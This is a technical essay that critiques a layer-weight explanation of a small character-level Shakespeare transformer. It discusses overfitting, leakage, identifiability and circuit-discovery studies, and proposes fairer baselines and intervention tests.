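Pather chose six similarity thresholds and six weights by trial and error. Only eleven of these twelve numbers can vary independently, because the program divides by the weighted total, so multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing. The post describes one set of 20,000 prompts, mentions no separate set for tuning, and refers readers to a notebook for the tuning history. If Pather tuned on the test prompts, the average distance of 0.17 is too favourable.

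Eleven numbers can't memorise 20,000 predictions. Each prediction covers 65 characters and so has 64 free probabilities, which makes about 1.3 million numbers in total. Trying many settings and keeping the best can still favour one that happens to suit the test prompts, but there is a rough limit to this effect. Suppose someone tries $K$ settings on the same $n$ prompts, and the distance varies between prompts with standard deviation $s$. On average, the best setting's score will be too low by at most about

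$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}$$

Pather's standard deviation was 0.12. Even after trying a million settings, the limit for 20,000 prompts is less than 0.005, so the corrected average would still round to 0.17. With only 50 prompts for both tuning and testing, the limit would be about 0.09, more than half of the reported distance.

Overfitting to these prompts is therefore a minor problem, but the formula applies only to new prompts drawn from the same text in the same way.

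### Choices outside the eleven numbers

The eleven numbers don't include Pather's other choices. Pather compared cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, tried strings of different lengths, and used a weighted sum because it gave the best results. Pather also tried several versions of the alignment test before settling on one.

These choices barely affect the limit above, which grows so slowly with the number of settings that a trillion settings would raise it only to about 0.006. They matter more for interpreting the result. For example, Pather found that strings with more similar FFN outputs often gave worse predictions, and suggested that some layers link prompts to broader classes of strings. That may be right, but Pather had already chosen the thresholds that gave the best match, so the match is weak evidence for it. A better test would be to predict in advance that layer 4, which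 has the lowest threshold, responds to broader patterns than layer 1, and then check the prediction on new prompts.

Pather reports that training the weights gave no better results than choosing them by hand. This makes it less likely that the manual search missed a much better set, at least for the same thresholds. The weights still might not work on other text, because training can overfit too, and different weights might do just as well. The post doesn't list the trained weights. If they were close to Pather's, that would be some evidence that the data support one particular set. If they were very different, the weights would be a poor guide to how much each layer matters.

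### Text unlike the tuning text

Even a separate test set can be too easy if it comes from the same kind of text. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this by simplifying small transformers and testing them on new kinds of input.

One group of models had two layers and learned to predict closing brackets in nested sequences such as "([]{})". To simplify a model, Friedman and colleagues took the vectors that the second layer's attention head uses to compute relevance scores and kept only their main directions, found from 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often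 disagreed with it.

A different simplification made the attention head give all its weight to the position with the highest score. It matched the original model well except on more deeply nested sequences, where it erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original. An explanation can therefore make a model look either less or more capable than it is on unfamiliar input.

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified attention heads agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages, although deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeated names. On repeated names, simplifying one head that seems to help the model copy earlier text reduced agreement to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

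These experiments simplified attention and didn't involve layer weights, but fitting layer weights to one collection of text carries the same risk. If a layer mainly helped the model copy a name from a hundred characters earlier, nothing in Pather's ten-character prompts would justify giving it a high weight.

### When the program has seen the answer

Pather's prompts come from the same text that the program searches, so each prompt matches itself at every layer and adds its true next character to the count. For most prompts, this adds a single correct answer. Pather drew the prompts from a list of distinct strings that occur about 1.3 times each on average, so at least 70% of the strings occur just once.

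The leak is tiny for "And only l", where one occurrence of the prompt adds 7.63 to a weighted total of about 1,243, or 0.6%. It matters more for unusual prompts. If only three other strings matched at each of layers 4 and 5, and every string occurred once, the prompt would supply a quarter of the evidence from those layers.

Counting the true answer can move the program closer to the model or further from it. Suppose the program gives the true next character a probability of 1 and the model gives it $p$. Their Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{p}}$, which is 0.07 if $p$ is 0.99 but 0.54 if $p$ is 0.5. Excluding each prompt from its own matches could therefore raise or lower the average of 0.17, and which it would do can't be determined from the published figures.

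The model was also trained on most of the answers. Pather reports a loss of 0.93 on the training text and 1.51 on held-out validation text, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 0.39 and 0.22 for the correct character. The model and the program may therefore agree partly because both draw on the same continuations. The program also seems to search the validation text, so prompts from it would still match themselves.

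### Different weights, same prediction

Suppose three layers give a token probabilities of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70, and the model gives it 0.61. Two very different sets of weights fit exactly:

$$0.5(0.60) + 0.5(0.62) + 0(0.70) = 0.61$$

$$0.9(0.60) + 0(0.62) + 0.1(0.70) = 0.61$$

Layer 2 gets half the weight in the first explanation and none in the second. Every set of weights of the form $(0.5+4t,\; 0.5-5t,\; t)$ fits exactly for any $t$ from 0 to 0.1. If all weights are positive or zero and add up to 1, the prediction still limits layer 1 to at least half the weight and layer 3 to at most a tenth.

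A second prompt can rule out all but one set of weights. Suppose the layers give another token probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, and the model gives it 0.40. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) still fit, but (0.9, 0, 0.1) gives 0.31. Only $t=0$ fits both prompts.

Adding prompts does less to reduce overfitting when two layers nearly always make the same predictions. If their probabilities never differ by more than 0.02, moving half of the total weight from one to the other changes the result by at most 0.01. If the explanation's errors are larger than that, we can't reliably tell which of the two layers should get the weight.

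Pather's 20,000 prompts probably rule out many sets of weights, but some of the six weights may be poorly determined. For "And only l", increasing layer 1's weight tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, would raise its share of the evidence only from 0.08% to 0.75%. The probes trained on BERT had a similar problem, since the layer with the highest weight sometimes changed when training began from a different random starting point.

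### Can a network have one correct explanation?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if suitable data could determine its value uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's internal workings are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations.

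Méloux and colleagues' first example was a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, by running it without the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

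They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and searching for neurons that matched each one's intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing those neurons affected the network's output just as changing the corresponding step affected the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. A test based on interventions is stricter than one based only on outputs, but more than one explanation still passed it here.

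The number of explanations increased with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four functions. Similarly, a second prompt narrowed down the layer weights above.

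They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers in the same way. If those layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, and otherwise it has none.

These networks are much simpler than language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which lets many circuits pass the test. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

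### Many circuits in language models

Two 2026 studies found similar results in transformer language models. Both looked for circuits, small sets of connections between attention heads and FFNs that could perform a task. This resembles searching for layer weights, since keeping or dropping a connection is like giving it a weight of 1 or 0, but there are many more weights to choose.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names. For example, it should prefer "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". They searched for a set of connections that could do the task when they removed all the others. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

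The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and both answered every test example correctly. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either set. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search to get 20 sets, the overlap kept shrinking. They also found a set of three connections that could do the task. Excluding any one of the three still left other sets that worked.

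Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many separate mechanisms for a single task, and that these coexist when it runs normally. Their evidence clearly shows that good performance on the task isn't enough to identify one set of connections. It is less clear that the intact model uses each set, because they found the sets by searching for connections that could still perform the task with more than 96% of the network removed.

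Other details suggest that the shared connections may be important. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, but these sets shared 96 despite the penalty. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The model still had 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections, so either the 96 shared ones mattered a great deal or some of the other remaining connections interfered.

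Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reach a different conclusion about what multiple circuits mean. They tested five Pythia models on copying, where a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should predict D. They ran the circuit search three times for each of four token-frequency bands and for a mixed control group, which gave 75 circuits in total.

The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but they generally worked across all frequency bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also suggested that they played the same role. Makou and colleagues therefore think the search found different versions of the same computation.

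To check that their tests could detect real differences, they also trained small transformers to use one of two rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed in six of these models that the rules relied on different components, and their method detected the difference in those models. In the Pythia experiments, the method could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own frequency band only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

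Less strict tests keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, even those the search didn't select. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Circuits don't always transfer as well as they did in Makou and colleagues' experiments. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different versions of the same task sometimes overlap little and work poorly on one another's examples. Testing one explanation on the data used to produce another is therefore useful for checking whether the two differ in substance.

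Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can be acceptable if people only need to predict or control a network. Likewise, if the only goal is to approximate the model's next-token distribution, any layer weights that do so on new text will serve. Ranking the layers is harder, because two sets of weights can produce nearly the same predictions but rank the layers differently.

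### The same output from another process

An explanation of the invented four-layer model could give layer 1 a weight of zero and still reproduce every token's score exactly, on both familiar and unfamiliar text. But it would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need layer 1's note about France.

A program may also predict text well without a transformer. The forum post *Gradient-free Single-pass Model Beats nanoGPT on Shakespeare* describes Beam, a character model built from tables of which characters follow which contexts. Beam combines predictions from contexts of different lengths, giving more weight to contexts that have occurred often and whose counts favour a few characters.

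The claim that Beam beats nanoGPT, Karpathy's code for training small transformers, needs independent confirmation. If it is true, counting can work very well on this kind of text without a transformer's FFN outputs, so Pather's average distance is weaker evidence of a shared process.

### A fairer test of layer weights

A better test would use separate pieces of text for the program to search, for tuning, and for the final test. Whole scenes or plays should stay together, because if ten-character strings were split at random, a string in the tuning set could share nine characters with one in the test set. The model shouldn't have trained on the test text, and some prompts should be longer or come from another kind of writing.

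The program could still search the model's training text, since Pather's theory is about what the model learned from it. If a prompt comes from that text, the program should exclude the place it came from. It also needs a fixed rule for prompts left with no matches.

The tuned weights should be compared with simpler alternatives on the same test prompts.

| Baseline | How to construct it | What equally good results would suggest |
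|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Convert each layer's counts into probabilities and average them | Tuning the weights adds nothing |
| Single layer | Use one layer's counts and ignore the rest | Combining layers adds nothing |
| Shuffled layers | Keep the tuned shares but assign them to different layers | It doesn't matter which layer gets which share |

Converting counts into probabilities keeps layer 6's many matches from dominating the first baseline, and it is also necessary before shuffling the weights. Three of Pather's six weights are equal, so only 120 of the 720 possible arrangements are different and need checking. If the original arrangement doesn't beat most of the others on the test text, there is little reason to link the weights to particular layers.

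Resampling can show how uncertain the average distance is. One draws 20,000 prompts from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval, which for Pather's result would run from about 0.166 to 0.169. If many prompts come from the same scenes, one should resample whole scenes, which would usually give a wider interval.

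The weights can be uncertain even when the interval for the average is narrow. Resampling the tuning text and choosing the weights again each time would show how much they vary. If layer 5's share stayed between 80% and 90%, the data would determine it fairly well. If it ranged from 20% to 90%, reporting only a single figure of 84% would be misleading. Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating a circuit search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

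Testing the tuning method on a problem with a known answer also helps. One could mix the layers' predictions using chosen weights, add some noise, and see whether the method recovers those weights. If it can't, even though the weighted-sum formula is correct by construction, its weights for a real model aren't reliable.

Tuning the thresholds and weights separately for each of Pather's three retrained models would show whether layer 5 dominates in them too or only in the original model. One could also compare the original program's output with the retrained models' predictions. If it matches them as well as it matches the original model's, the program probably captures regularities in Shakespeare's text more than the workings of one particular model. The published averages aren't enough to tell, because they are compatible with a distance of anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.27 between the program's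 output and the retrained models' predictions.

The last part of the test is to change the model and see whether the explanation predicts the result. In Pather's theory, the final prediction is a weighted sum of each layer's prediction, so a layer's direct contribution is a fair place to start. For "And only l", one could remove layer 5's FFN output from the final sum and leave layer 6's output unchanged. Without layer 5's counts, layer 4 supplies 84% of the remaining evidence and layer 6 about 12%, so the model's prediction should move towards the characters that follow layer 4's matches.

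One could also replace layer 5's FFN output with its output from another prompt, such as "hing tremb". The program would then use that prompt's matches at layer 5, and its prediction should change in the same direction as the model's. If layer 6 is recomputed after the replacement, the program has to search again using layer 6's new output. Repeating this for every layer and many prompts would show whether layers with larger shares produce larger changes, and whether the tuned weights predict those changes better than equal weights do.
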